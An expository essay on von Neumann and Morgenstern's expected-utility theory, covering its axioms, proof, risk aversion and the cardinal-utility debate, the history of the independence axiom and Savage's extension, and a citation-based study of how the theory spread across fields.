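# Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory as a borrowed framework: how it spread and where it fits

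## What did von Neumann and Morgenstern prove?

Expected-utility theory is a theory of choice between options whose results depend on chance. It treats people as if they gave each possible result a number, called its utility, multiplied each number by the probability of that result, added up the products, and picked the option with the largest total. Versions of the idea go back to the eighteenth century. Its modern form comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that the utilities can be derived from a few conditions on a person's preferences instead of being assumed. Economists made this their standard account of choice under risk. Psychologists, biologists, moral philosophers, health researchers, political scientists and designers of artificial agents have since borrowed parts of it.

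The book was about games of strategy, and utility was a side issue. Players in such games often face payoffs that depend on chance, so the theory needed payoffs that one can sensibly average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called their standpoint on the measurement of utility "mainly opportunistic" and gave it part of the first chapter. In the 1944 edition they stated the axioms and promised a proof in a journal, but they printed the proof as an appendix to the second edition in 1947 instead.

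### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson applies the word to any risky option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or finds it suitable to act as if she knew. An operation that has succeeded in 99% of a million similar cases is one example. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and understood them as long-run frequencies. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the theory by deriving both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, an approach called subjective expected utility.

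Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. The notation pA + (1−p)B means the mixture that yields lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. The theory treats such a mixture as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same overall odds. In Stefánsson's example, a £5,000 prize for getting three heads in a row from a fair coin is worth exactly as much as a £5,000 prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, because both have a one-in-eight chance. Some textbooks list this as an extra axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, while others build it into the definition of a lottery.

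A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that the person is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that the person either prefers A to B or is indifferent.

### The four axioms

The first axiom is completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Someone comparing two pension plans, for example, must prefer one or be indifferent, and cannot have no view. Stefánsson points out that this is easy to accept for pension plans but much harder if the options include curing cancer and eradicating poverty. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard of rationality, because it covers hypothetical choices that nobody will ever face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already conceded that the axiom was open to doubt. They remarked that a mathematical theory is still possible without it, but that utility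 then consists of several numbers instead of one.

Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular. The standard argument against such preferences is the money pump. Starting with a week at home, Maurice would swap it for the mountains, the mountains for Rome, and Rome for home, paying a little each time and ending where he began with less money.

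Maurice could reply that "home" may really be two outcomes, because staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly and staying at home after turning down Rome is not. His preferences would then not form a circle. But Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that if anyone may split outcomes at will, no pattern of choice ever violates transitivity. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. Whether or not one accepts his rule, people in every field that uses the axiom have to decide what counts as the same outcome before it has any content.

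Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. This means that however good or bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it will not reverse a strict preference. If A is a gain of £10, B is no change and C is death, continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for £10. Many people say they would never accept such a gamble, but Stefánsson observes that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped.

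The last axiom, independence, matters most to the result. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every lottery C and every p above 0, and the same holds for indifference. Suppose a guest prefers tea to coffee, and the host will toss a coin and serve him his order on heads or milk on tails. He should still order tea. Milk is equally likely and equally good for him whichever drink he orders, so only what he gets on heads can matter to his choice. The 1944 list did not contain independence as a separate axiom. The four-axiom version now in common use derives from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, according to the online guide *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*. Independence is also the axiom that people most famously violate in experiments.

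### The theorem

Let u be a function that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The theorem has two parts. First, a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. Second, u is unique except for its zero point and unit. Another function u' represents the same preferences in this way exactly when u' = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a > 0. A representation theorem, like this one, proves that preferences obeying given axioms can be described as maximising a certain quantity.

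The theorem lets us use a person's preferences among gambles to place outcomes on a utility scale, as well as rank them. Suppose someone who prefers more money to less considers £50 for sure exactly as good as a 70% chance of £100 with nothing otherwise. We can choose the zero and unit of the scale freely, so we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The sure £50 must have the same expected utility, so u(50) = 0.7.

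That one answer also determines how the person must choose between some other gambles. Suppose the same person is offered either a 50% chance of £50 or a 30% chance of £100. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the second 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the person must prefer the first, even though its average payoff is lower (£25 rather than £30). Independence gives the same result without using utilities. The £50 is as good to this person as a 70% chance of £100, so a 50% chance of £50 is as good as a 50% chance of a 70% chance of £100. That amounts to a 35% chance of £100, which is better than a 30% chance.

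### Why it is true

The general proof applies that last piece of reasoning to every lottery at once. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote out the proof for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each inference. The proof has three steps.

Utilities can be calibrated against a best and a worst outcome, which completeness and transitivity guarantee when there are finitely many outcomes. If the person is indifferent between these two, every outcome gets utility 0 and the proof is complete. Otherwise, any outcome x can be compared with tickets that give the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Independence implies that a ticket with a higher p is always better. As p rises from 0 to 1, the tickets go from no better than x to no worse than x, and continuity implies that the person is indifferent between x and the ticket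 at the crossing point. If that ticket were worse than x, it would still be worse after a small enough increase in p, so the crossing point would be higher. If it were better than x, it would still be better after a small enough decrease in p, so the crossing point would be lower. The utility of x, written u(x), is the value of p at the crossing point, which is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

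We can replace each outcome of any lottery with the ticket that the person finds exactly as good. Independence guarantees that the person is indifferent between the lottery before and after each replacement.

The result is a compound lottery whose only final prizes are the best outcome and the worst. It reduces to a single ticket whose chance of the best outcome is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery is therefore as good as a ticket whose chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the person prefers tickets with a higher chance of the best outcome, they rank lotteries by expected utility.

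In this construction, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of the best prize at which a person would be indifferent between the lottery and a gamble on the best and worst prizes. When there is no best or worst outcome, as when sums of money have no upper limit, *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* first assigns utilities to the lotteries ranked between two chosen ones. It then widens that range step by step, rescaling each time so that the utilities already assigned don't change.

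It is easier to prove the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the first two axioms hold. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a high number and a low one can be as close as one likes to either. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C adds the same amount, (1−p) times the expected utility of C, to both sides of the comparison. Preferences that violate any of the axioms therefore can't be described by expected utility.

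### Risk aversion

The person in the example would also choose a sure £50 over an even chance of £100 or nothing. The gamble pays £50 on average, but its expected utility is only 0.5, while the utility of a sure £50 is 0.7. Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to any lottery with the same average payoff, and in this theory it is represented by the shape of the utility function. The first £50 adds 0.7 to this person's utility and the second adds only 0.3, so a graph of utility against money gets flatter as the amount increases.

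Mathematicians call such a curve concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies below the curve. For an even gamble between two sums, the height of the line at its midpoint is the expected utility of the gamble, and the height of the curve directly above is the utility of receiving the average payoff for certain. The curve is higher, so the person prefers the certain sum, and the same holds at other odds. Someone with a concave utility function therefore declines an even bet to win or lose £5,000. Someone with a convex function, which steepens as wealth grows, accepts the bet, and someone whose function is a straight line is indifferent to it.

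All of this concerns attitudes to risk in money. Stefánsson stresses that the theory does not allow caution about utility itself. A person who obeys the axioms is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same expected utility, however widely the possible results of one are spread.

### What the numbers can be used for

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature. When people could tell only that one body was warmer than another, any numbers in the right order would do as a temperature scale. Thermometers later narrowed the choice to scales that differ only in zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Most economists of the 1940s thought of utility as only a ranking, like temperature before thermometers. Choices between gambles narrow the possible utility scales in the same way, to ones that differ only in zero and unit.

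The earlier example shows how much freedom remains in choosing the utilities. Multiplying 0, 0.7 and 1 by ten and adding five gives 5, 12 and 15. The two gambles then score 8.5 and 8.0, in the same order as before. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which keeps the three outcomes in order but reverses the ranking of the gambles, which now score 0.245 and 0.30. An error in Li's paper illustrates the same point. The paper gives Paris, Rome and a remote village the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, then presents 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent scale. Multiplying by four and adding one gives the correct values for Paris and the village, but Rome should be 3.8. With Rome at 3.5, a traveller would give it up for a gamble between Paris and the village if the chance of Paris were above 62.5%, rather than the 70% implied by the original utilities.

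A statement such as "£100 has 1.4 times the utility of £50" is therefore meaningless, since the ratio on the second scale is 1.25. Comparisons of differences stay the same under every permitted change of scale. On both scales, the step from nothing to £50 is 7/3 as large as the step from £50 to £100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated how to test such comparisons with a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is greater, we can offer this person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If the person chooses the coffee, its utility is more than halfway up from milk to tea, so the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea.

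The method doesn't allow us to compare one person's utilities with another's. Suppose Ann's utilities for nothing, £50 and £100 are 0, 0.7 and 1, and Bob's are 0, 0.5 and 1. On these scales £50 seems to do more for Ann, but Bob's choices are described equally well by 0, 1 and 2, and on that scale £50 seems to do more for Bob. Their choices between gambles can't determine which pair of scales to use. We could agree to run everybody's scale from 0 to 1, but we would then be assuming, in effect, that the best and worst outcomes matter equally to everyone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that they were considering "only utilities experienced by one person". The worry is older than their theory. Narens and Luce (1983) trace the usual case against such comparisons to principles like that of the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling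 in one mind with that in another.

### Does utility measure anything felt?

The phrase "utilities experienced by one person" makes utility sound like a sensation, but a page earlier von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined it very differently. They asked whether they had begged the question, since a person might enjoy or dread the act of taking a chance, and a simple average of utilities would leave that out. They answered that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that, given the axioms, one cannot even formulate a separate utility of gambling without contradiction. They thought the reduction of compound lotteries was the postulate that came closest to excluding a utility of gambling, and they defended it as plausible unless economists acquired a much more refined psychology.

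Thoma calls the two views of utility constructivist and realist. For a constructivist, utility is a convenient way of writing down preferences, and a person whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities. For a realist, utility is a psychological quantity that exists whether or not anyone offers the person a gamble. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took this quantity to be pleasure, but a theory of rational choice based on pleasure would make it irrational ever to give up one's own pleasure for someone else's. Modern realists mostly speak of strength of desire instead.

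An example adapted from Stefánsson shows how the two readings differ. Two people both insist that each extra pound matters to them exactly as much as the last. One takes an even bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses, explaining that she hates gambling. Her choices give her a concave utility function. A constructivist accepts that function as a correct summary of what she does, while a realist rejects it as an account of why she does it, because it represents her dislike of risk as a declining interest in money. Economists have often answered that they need only an as-if model, one meant to predict choices without describing how people make them. Stefánsson reports that several philosophers reply that an adviser who recommends an option *because* it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist independently of the choice. The reply has force, but constructivist utilities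 can still be useful for advice. An adviser can infer them from simple gambles and use them to work out what consistency requires in complicated ones, as with the 35% and the 30% above.

The readings also matter when philosophers turn the theorem into an argument about rationality. A descriptive theory says how agents do choose, and a normative theory says how they rationally should. The theorem is a piece of mathematics and by itself does neither. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the three premises that make it normative: rational preferences satisfy the axioms; preferences that satisfy the axioms maximise the expected value of some function u; and u is the person's true utility function. It follows that rational people maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only the second premise. The third is true by definition for a constructivist, but for a realist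 it can fail. If the woman who hates gambling really values £0, £50 and £100 at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the utilities derived from her choices are 0, 0.7 and 1, then she obeys every axiom and still does not maximise the expected value of her true utility. Her choices between gambles could not reveal the mismatch, so a realist needs some other kind of evidence. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, says there is still no consensus on whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

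Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does not require the ordering to belong to a mind. They wrote their axioms for an unspecified "system" of entities with an ordering and a way of combining any two of them in given proportions, and they likened the combining to finding the centre of gravity of two weights. The theory is therefore a template that different fields can reuse by reinterpreting its terms. The outcomes may be sums of money, years of life or numbers of offspring, and the ordering may belong to a shopper, a government or a machine. The theorem applies in each case if the ordering satisfies all four axioms.

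## Why did economists accept the theory?

According to Moscati, most economists used an earlier version of expected-utility theory, with some reservations, between the 1870s and the 1910s, but few still supported it by the early 1940s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were therefore writing for readers who thought they already knew what was wrong with it.

### Why numbers looked like a step back

The earlier version began as an explanation of why people turn down gambles with a high average payoff. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer described a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The player wins one écu (a French coin) if tails comes on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The average payoff is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + …, which is infinite, yet nobody sensible would pay a fortune to play. Cramer argued that 100 million yields more satisfaction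 than 10 million, "but not 10 times as much". If the satisfaction from a sum of money equals its square root, for example, the average satisfaction from the game is about 1.71, the same as from 2.9 écus for certain.

This explanation works only if satisfaction has a size. In the early twentieth century the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that a theory of what consumers buy doesn't need this assumption. Suppose we can represent a shopper's ranking of baskets by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of bottles of wine. With one bottle in the basket, one, two and three loaves score 1, 2 and 3, so each loaf adds the same amount. If we square the scores, we get 1, 4 and 9, and each loaf adds more than the last. If we take logarithms of the original scores, each loaf adds less. The baskets rank in the same order on all three scales, and the shopper buys the same things at any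 given prices, so we can't work out from her purchases which scale is right.

Economists call utility ordinal if it only ranks options, and cardinal if it is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The ordinal view had won by the end of the 1930s. Paul Samuelson, soon to be one of the most influential economists in America, supported it from about the middle of 1938, according to *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his years at Harvard. On this view, Cramer's "not 10 times as much" was meaningless because no purchase could confirm or refute it.

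Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory made utilities cardinal again. Samuelson in 1950 and William Baumol in 1951 both condemned it for seeming to return to pre-Pareto economics, as the HET Website's *The Early Debates* recounts. Economists took most of the 1950s to work out which parts of the theory were ordinal. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of £50 had an expected utility of 0.35 and a 30% chance of £100 had an expected utility of 0.30. Squaring these gives 0.1225 and 0.09, which are in the same order, so the expected utilities of whole lotteries are as ordinal as the shopper's scores for baskets. Only the utilities of the separate outcomes are cardinal, since squaring those before averaging them can reverse the ranking. In 1958 Baumol, who had by then accepted the theory, called this a "cardinal utility which is ordinal".

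Pareto's followers had studied choices between baskets of goods that involved no risk, and they were right that such choices reveal only a ranking. Choices between gambles reveal more if they satisfy the axioms. The dispute therefore moved from whether utility could be a number to whether anyone had good reason to accept the axioms.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern borrowed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected the objection that utility can't be measured, and they answered it by comparing utility to temperature. Part of their argument was that before physicists had a mathematical theory of heat, they were in a worse position to measure it than economists of the 1940s were to measure their own quantities. Precise measurements of heat came out of the theory. The example shows that a lack of measurements is no reason to put off building a theory. It gives less support to the hope that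 utility will turn out to be measurable, because physicists could check one kind of thermometer against another, whereas expected-utility theory provides only one way to measure utility, through choices between gambles.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern adopted the axiomatic method of the mathematician David Hilbert, whose 1899 book on geometry treats points, lines and planes as whatever things satisfy the axioms. They cited Hilbert when they defined a game. They left the concepts in the definition unnamed to keep everyday associations out of the proofs, and postponed interpretation until the exact analysis was finished. In the chapter on utility, they also wanted each axiom to have an intuitive meaning that a reader could judge directly. Abstraction can conflict with this aim, and the trouble over the independence axiom arose because abstraction had hidden something that readers would have wanted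 to judge.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it unlikely that "a mere repetition of the tricks which served us so well in ..." would work for social phenomena. Newton's mechanics had needed a new mathematics, the calculus, and they expected economics to need inventions of similar importance. Their warning was about particular techniques, since in the same pages they dismissed the idea that the human element prevents economics from being treated mathematically. Their own new mathematics was the theory of games. The utility theory that other fields later borrowed is the part of their book closest to physics, with its comparisons to temperature, mass and centres of gravity.

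### Insurance and lottery tickets

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, both at the University of Chicago, made the first prominent case for the theory as a description of what people do. Around 1900 the British economist Alfred Marshall had seen that people's willingness to enter unfair lotteries was a problem for expected utility. If each extra pound is worth less than the one before, as most economists believed, nobody should buy a ticket that pays back less on average than it costs. In a 1948 article Friedman and Savage replied that a utility scale derived from choices between gambles need not follow that rule. It could grow flatter up to a person's present income and steeper above it.

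Suppose a man's utility scale gives one unit to each pound near his present income, but an average of 2.5 units to each pound of a £20,000 loss or a £100,000 gain. A 1% risk of losing £20,000 costs him £200 on average but lowers his expected utility by 500 units, so he will gladly pay £250 for insurance. A £10 lottery ticket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of £100,000 pays back only £5 on average. But that chance adds 12.5 units to his expected utility, and giving up £10 loses him only 10, so he buys the ticket as well. Friedman and Savage suggested that the steep stretch of the curve above present income reflects the attraction of rising into a higher social class. They had the curve flatten again at high incomes to explain why lotteries tend to offer several large prizes instead of a single enormous one.

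Samuelson was not impressed. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's research on the episode, quotes his remark that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". Friedman and Savage's curve also has an awkward implication, which Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952. Someone whose income lies in the middle of the steep stretch should be eager to stake large sums on a fair coin toss, and few people at any income are. Friedman and Savage had shown that expected utility is compatible with buying both insurance and lottery tickets, but they had chosen the shape of the curve to fit those two facts, so the facts gave the theory little independent support. Samuelson changed his mind because of an argument about one of the axioms.

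### The missing axiom

Readers of the 1944 and 1947 editions could not find the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, used publications, letters and conversations with the participants to work out what had happened to it. The axioms in the book are about objects called utilities, which a modern reader can best understand as indifference classes. Each class contains all the options that a person finds equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that one can mix two classes in given proportions, just as one can mix two lotteries.

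That step contains the independence axiom. Suppose someone is indifferent between a concert ticket and £60. The ticket and the money then belong to the same class, and a formula that mixes this class with another gives the same result for both. So a coin toss for the ticket or nothing must be as good as a coin toss for £60 or nothing. Fishburn and Wakker compare this with adding masses. We can speak of adding two masses only because replacing one object on a scale with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Experiments established this for masses long ago, but the equivalent for lotteries is a substantial claim about preferences, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had built into their notation.

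Several people noticed the gap at about the same time. Herman Rubin stated the axiom in a 1949 working paper. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash each published a version in the same 1950 issue of the journal *Econometrica*, and neither claimed to have invented it. Norman Dalkey explained in 1949 how the original system had concealed the axiom, but few people read him. Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation in 1952. Many later writers credited Samuelson, partly because an editorial note in *Econometrica* did so. In the preface to their 1953 edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that their way of combining utilities already covered what they called the "Samuelson-Malinvaud" axiom.

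A diagram that Marschak introduced in 1950 shows how much the theory depends on the independence axiom. Each point represents a lottery whose only prizes are nothing, £50 and £100. The horizontal axis shows the probability of winning nothing and the vertical axis shows the probability of winning £100, so the points fill a triangle. Curves connect lotteries that a person finds equally good, and the first three axioms allow those curves to bend in many ways.

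Independence makes the indifference curves straight and parallel. If A and B are equally good, then mixing A with B must be as good as mixing B with B, which is just B, so every point on the line between them is equally good. Mixing both A and B with a third lottery in the same proportions moves the line without turning it, and its two ends must still be equally good. For the person in the earlier example, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, all the lines have a slope of 7/3. Wherever she starts, she will accept a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance of getting nothing in return for a rise of 7 points in the chance of getting £100, with the chance of £50 falling by 10 points.

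An economist committed to ordinal utility could accept completeness, transitivity and continuity, because they yield only a ranking of lotteries. The independence axiom turns that ranking into a cardinal scale, so Samuelson came to focus his objections to the theory on it.

### Samuelson changes his mind

According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), Samuelson wrote three papers attacking the new theory between mid-April and early May 1950. He was suspicious of it because of his doctoral dissertation, written by 1940, in which he had worked out when we can write the utility of a basket of goods as a sum, with one term for each good. We can do this only if the rate at which a consumer will trade one good for another never depends on the quantities of the other goods. It often does, because real goods complement each other. For example, how many apples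 someone will give up for a right shoe depends on how many left shoes she has.

Expected utility is also a sum, with one term for each outcome. Samuelson saw it as another convenient special case that no one had reason to expect in real life. If the value of a right shoe depends on the left shoes that come with it, the value of one prize in a lottery might also depend on the other prizes.

Samuelson argued the matter by letter with Savage, Marschak and Friedman between May and September 1950, and both sides made concessions. Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1948 that a condition weaker than independence was enough. Their condition in effect requires any mixture of two equally good lotteries to be as good as either. Samuelson convinced Savage that it was not enough. In Marschak's triangle, the weaker condition makes the indifference curves straight but allows them to fan out, and only full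 independence makes them parallel.

Savage in turn convinced Samuelson that a rational person should satisfy the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage began with a book-making argument, in which someone who violates the axiom accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage imagined two actions, the second of which has a consequence at least as good as the first's in every possible event and a better one in at least one event. Any "sane preferer", he wrote, would prefer the second. If the consequences are themselves lotteries, this is the reasoning that led the guest in the earlier example to order tea, and it yields independence.

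Samuelson, who firmly supported the theory by 1952, emphasised a different argument in his own account. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, Samuelson (1952) attributed his conversion to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". A shopper takes home left and right shoes together, but the holder of a lottery ticket receives only one of the possible prizes. Prizes that nobody ever has together can't complement each other as shoes do. The two accounts fit together, because Savage's comparison of actions one event at a time is reasonable only if what happens in one event does not affect the value of what happens in another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noted that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive and therefore can't be complements.

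### Does the reply succeed?

The HET Website illustrates the reply with two travel agencies. One offers a free ticket to Paris and the other a free ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both then announce a 20% chance that customers will receive vouchers for London theatres instead of their ticket. You have no reason to switch to the second agency, even though theatre vouchers go well with a trip to London, because you would never have both the vouchers and the ticket. Samuelson's original objection fails in the same way.

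If the 20% prize is a viewing of a film set in Paris, the answer is less obvious. You might enjoy the film if you had chosen the second agency, but sit through it cursing your luck if you had chosen the first, because you could have been in Paris. The film and the trip are still mutually exclusive, but missing the trip has changed what the film is worth to you. Planning can have a similar effect. Someone may be indifferent between a week in Norway and a week in Spain but dislike choosing by coin toss on the morning of departure, because she would have to pack for both.

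A defender of the axiom can answer that watching the film after missing a trip to Paris is a different outcome from watching it after missing a trip to London. This saves the axiom, but the theorem also assumes preferences over every lottery that one can form from the outcomes, including one that gives "watching the film after just missing a trip to Paris" for certain. That lottery makes no sense, because if the film was certain, there was no trip to miss.

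So the reply answers the objection Samuelson first raised, and it removes economists' main reason for expecting lotteries to behave like baskets of goods. It does not prove independence, which also requires the claim that regret, planning and anything else connecting an outcome with its alternatives either should not matter to a rational person or can be counted as part of the outcome.

### Probabilities from preferences

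Marschak's axioms, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, took the probabilities as known, so they suited roulette wheels better than wars or new inventions. Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that the most important business decisions involve uncertainty that nobody can measure, and he thought this uncertainty explained profit. John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that we can't even rank all of them. Marschak explicitly set such cases aside, as Zappia (2022) points out in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*.

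Savage brought them in with *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described a decision by means of states, which are the ways the uncertain facts may turn out, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. His central axiom is the sure-thing principle. In his own illustration, a businessman would buy a piece of property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. An example adapted from Fishburn and Wakker shows the general form, with bets on a race between three horses:

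| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $20 | $0 | $50 |
| g | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| f′ | $60 | $0 | $50 |
| g′ | $60 | $10 | $30 |

If horse 1 wins, f and g pay the same, so only the other two columns can matter to the choice between them. Those columns are unchanged in f′ and g′. Anyone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

The table contains no probabilities. Savage derived them from preferences between bets with the same prize. Someone who would rather win $100 if horse 2 wins than if horse 3 wins evidently thinks horse 2 more likely to win. To put a number on her belief, we can compare the race with a series of coin tosses whose possible results she considers equally likely. If she finds a bet on horse 2 exactly as good as a bet on three of eight such results, her probability for horse 2 is 3/8. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies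 all his axioms acts as if she had one set of probabilities P and one utility function u, and ranked each act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s.

The sure-thing principle alone doesn't give this result. With at least three events and some technical conditions, it implies only that we can score a bet by adding up one number for each event, and the scale for money may differ from event to event. Someone who bets on rain may think rain likely, or she may need money more on wet days, and we can't tell which from her bets. Savage needed further axioms to make the value of a consequence the same in every state.

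If the probabilities are known, this gap closes. Suppose the events are equally likely and only the probability of each prize matters. Swapping prizes between events then makes no difference, so the scale for money must be the same in every event, apart from an added constant. The sum becomes an average of utilities, which is expected utility. In that setting the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent, although Fishburn and Wakker note that the proof is harder than people have often thought.

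### From statistics to economics

Savage did not write his book mainly for economists. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated statistics as a matter of deciding what to do. In early 1943 a US Navy captain complained that statisticians' tests of naval shells required thousands of rounds, when an experienced officer could often see the result after a few hundred. Wald devised a procedure for deciding after each round whether to stop or continue. More generally, he asked statisticians to choose the rule that keeps down the expected loss from wrong decisions. Savage hoped to justify the standard methods of statistics as the choices of a rational person with subjective probabilities. By his own admission he failed, yet economists adopted the theory of choice he had built for the purpose. Marschak had noticed the link between economics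 and statistics in 1946, when he wrote that in von Neumann's theory "to be an economic man, one must be a statistical man".

Giocoli offers only tentative reasons for this success, including economists' existing understanding of rationality as consistency and the reform of American business schools after the war. Zappia emphasises the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, an institute for mathematical economics directed by Marschak and then Tjalling Koopmans. Savage had close links with its members, who wanted economists to reason from explicit axioms. A theory of uncertainty based on what Koopmans in 1957 called "postulates that seem unobjectionable" was what they were looking for. Knight and Keynes had left nothing comparable that economists could easily put into a model.

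Zappia's archival material is good evidence of what the people at Cowles were trying to do, but weaker evidence of why economists elsewhere followed them, because many probably never read the proofs. Savage's framework was also easy to use. Economists could study insurance or investment with ordinary calculus once they had written down the possible states, a probability for each and a utility function. But ease of use alone does not explain why Samuelson accepted the theory, since he knew how convenient it was and still held out until he had an argument for the axiom.

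### From description to norm

The argument that persuaded Samuelson was about what a sane person would prefer, not how people behave. Savage's own reasons changed during the same correspondence. In 1948 he and Friedman had defended expected utility as an as-if model, to be judged by its predictions. After 1950 he relied on the appeal of the axioms as standards of rational choice. So when the French economist Maurice Allais, at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, presented choices that violate independence, Savage could treat them as mistakes.

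The change was gradual. Zappia, in *Rationality under uncertainty*, dates the emphasis on what an ideal agent should do to the late 1940s. But many economists went on using the theory as a description, and Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, found that experimenters of the 1950s were confident that it described behaviour. Widespread doubts arose only in the mid-1970s. The theory was also disputed as a norm. Allais and Savage disagreed in Paris about whether a rational person must satisfy independence, as *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) recounts. And economists can't predict how much insurance people will buy from a norm alone. They must also assume that people are roughly as rational as the norm requires, which is again a claim about behaviour.

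Samuelson himself came to use the theory to correct other people. His 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty* describes a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Suppose the colleague would also refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he could reach along the way, from about $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. After 99 bets he would rather not play the last one, whatever had happened so far, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. For the same reason he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson treated the colleague's answer as a fallacy about the law of large numbers, whereas an economist testing whether expected utility describes how people choose would have recorded it as evidence against the theory.

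## How did the theory spread, and what changes when a model moves between fields?

Few social scientists of the 1940s could follow the mathematics in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which relied on set theory and topology rather than the calculus economists were used to. By 1970 its ideas had nevertheless reached statistics, psychology, political science, finance and biology. Doehne and Herfeld, in *The Diffusion of Scientific Innovations*, used citations to trace how they spread. Doehne and Herfeld doubted that scientific ideas stay the same as they spread, although studies of how new products catch on usually assume this of products. They took from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that someone has to translate a new theory into a field's own language before its specialists can use it, and the theory may change in the process.

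### A map made from citations

They began with 4,905 articles, conference papers and book chapters from 1984 to 2014 that cite the 1944 book. In the bibliographies of these publications, they found 1,967 works from 1944 to 1970. They relied on later publications because databases cover the early years poorly and many papers of the 1950s mention von Neumann–Morgenstern utility without citing the book.

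They then linked works that later authors had cited together. A single joint citation is weak evidence that two works are related. For example, a 2005 article on scientific revolutions and chaos theory cites the 1944 book alongside a work on child psychology by Jean Piaget and the autobiography of the physicist Max Planck, neither of which has much to do with utility. Doehne and Herfeld therefore required at least three joint citations for a link, which left 936 works.

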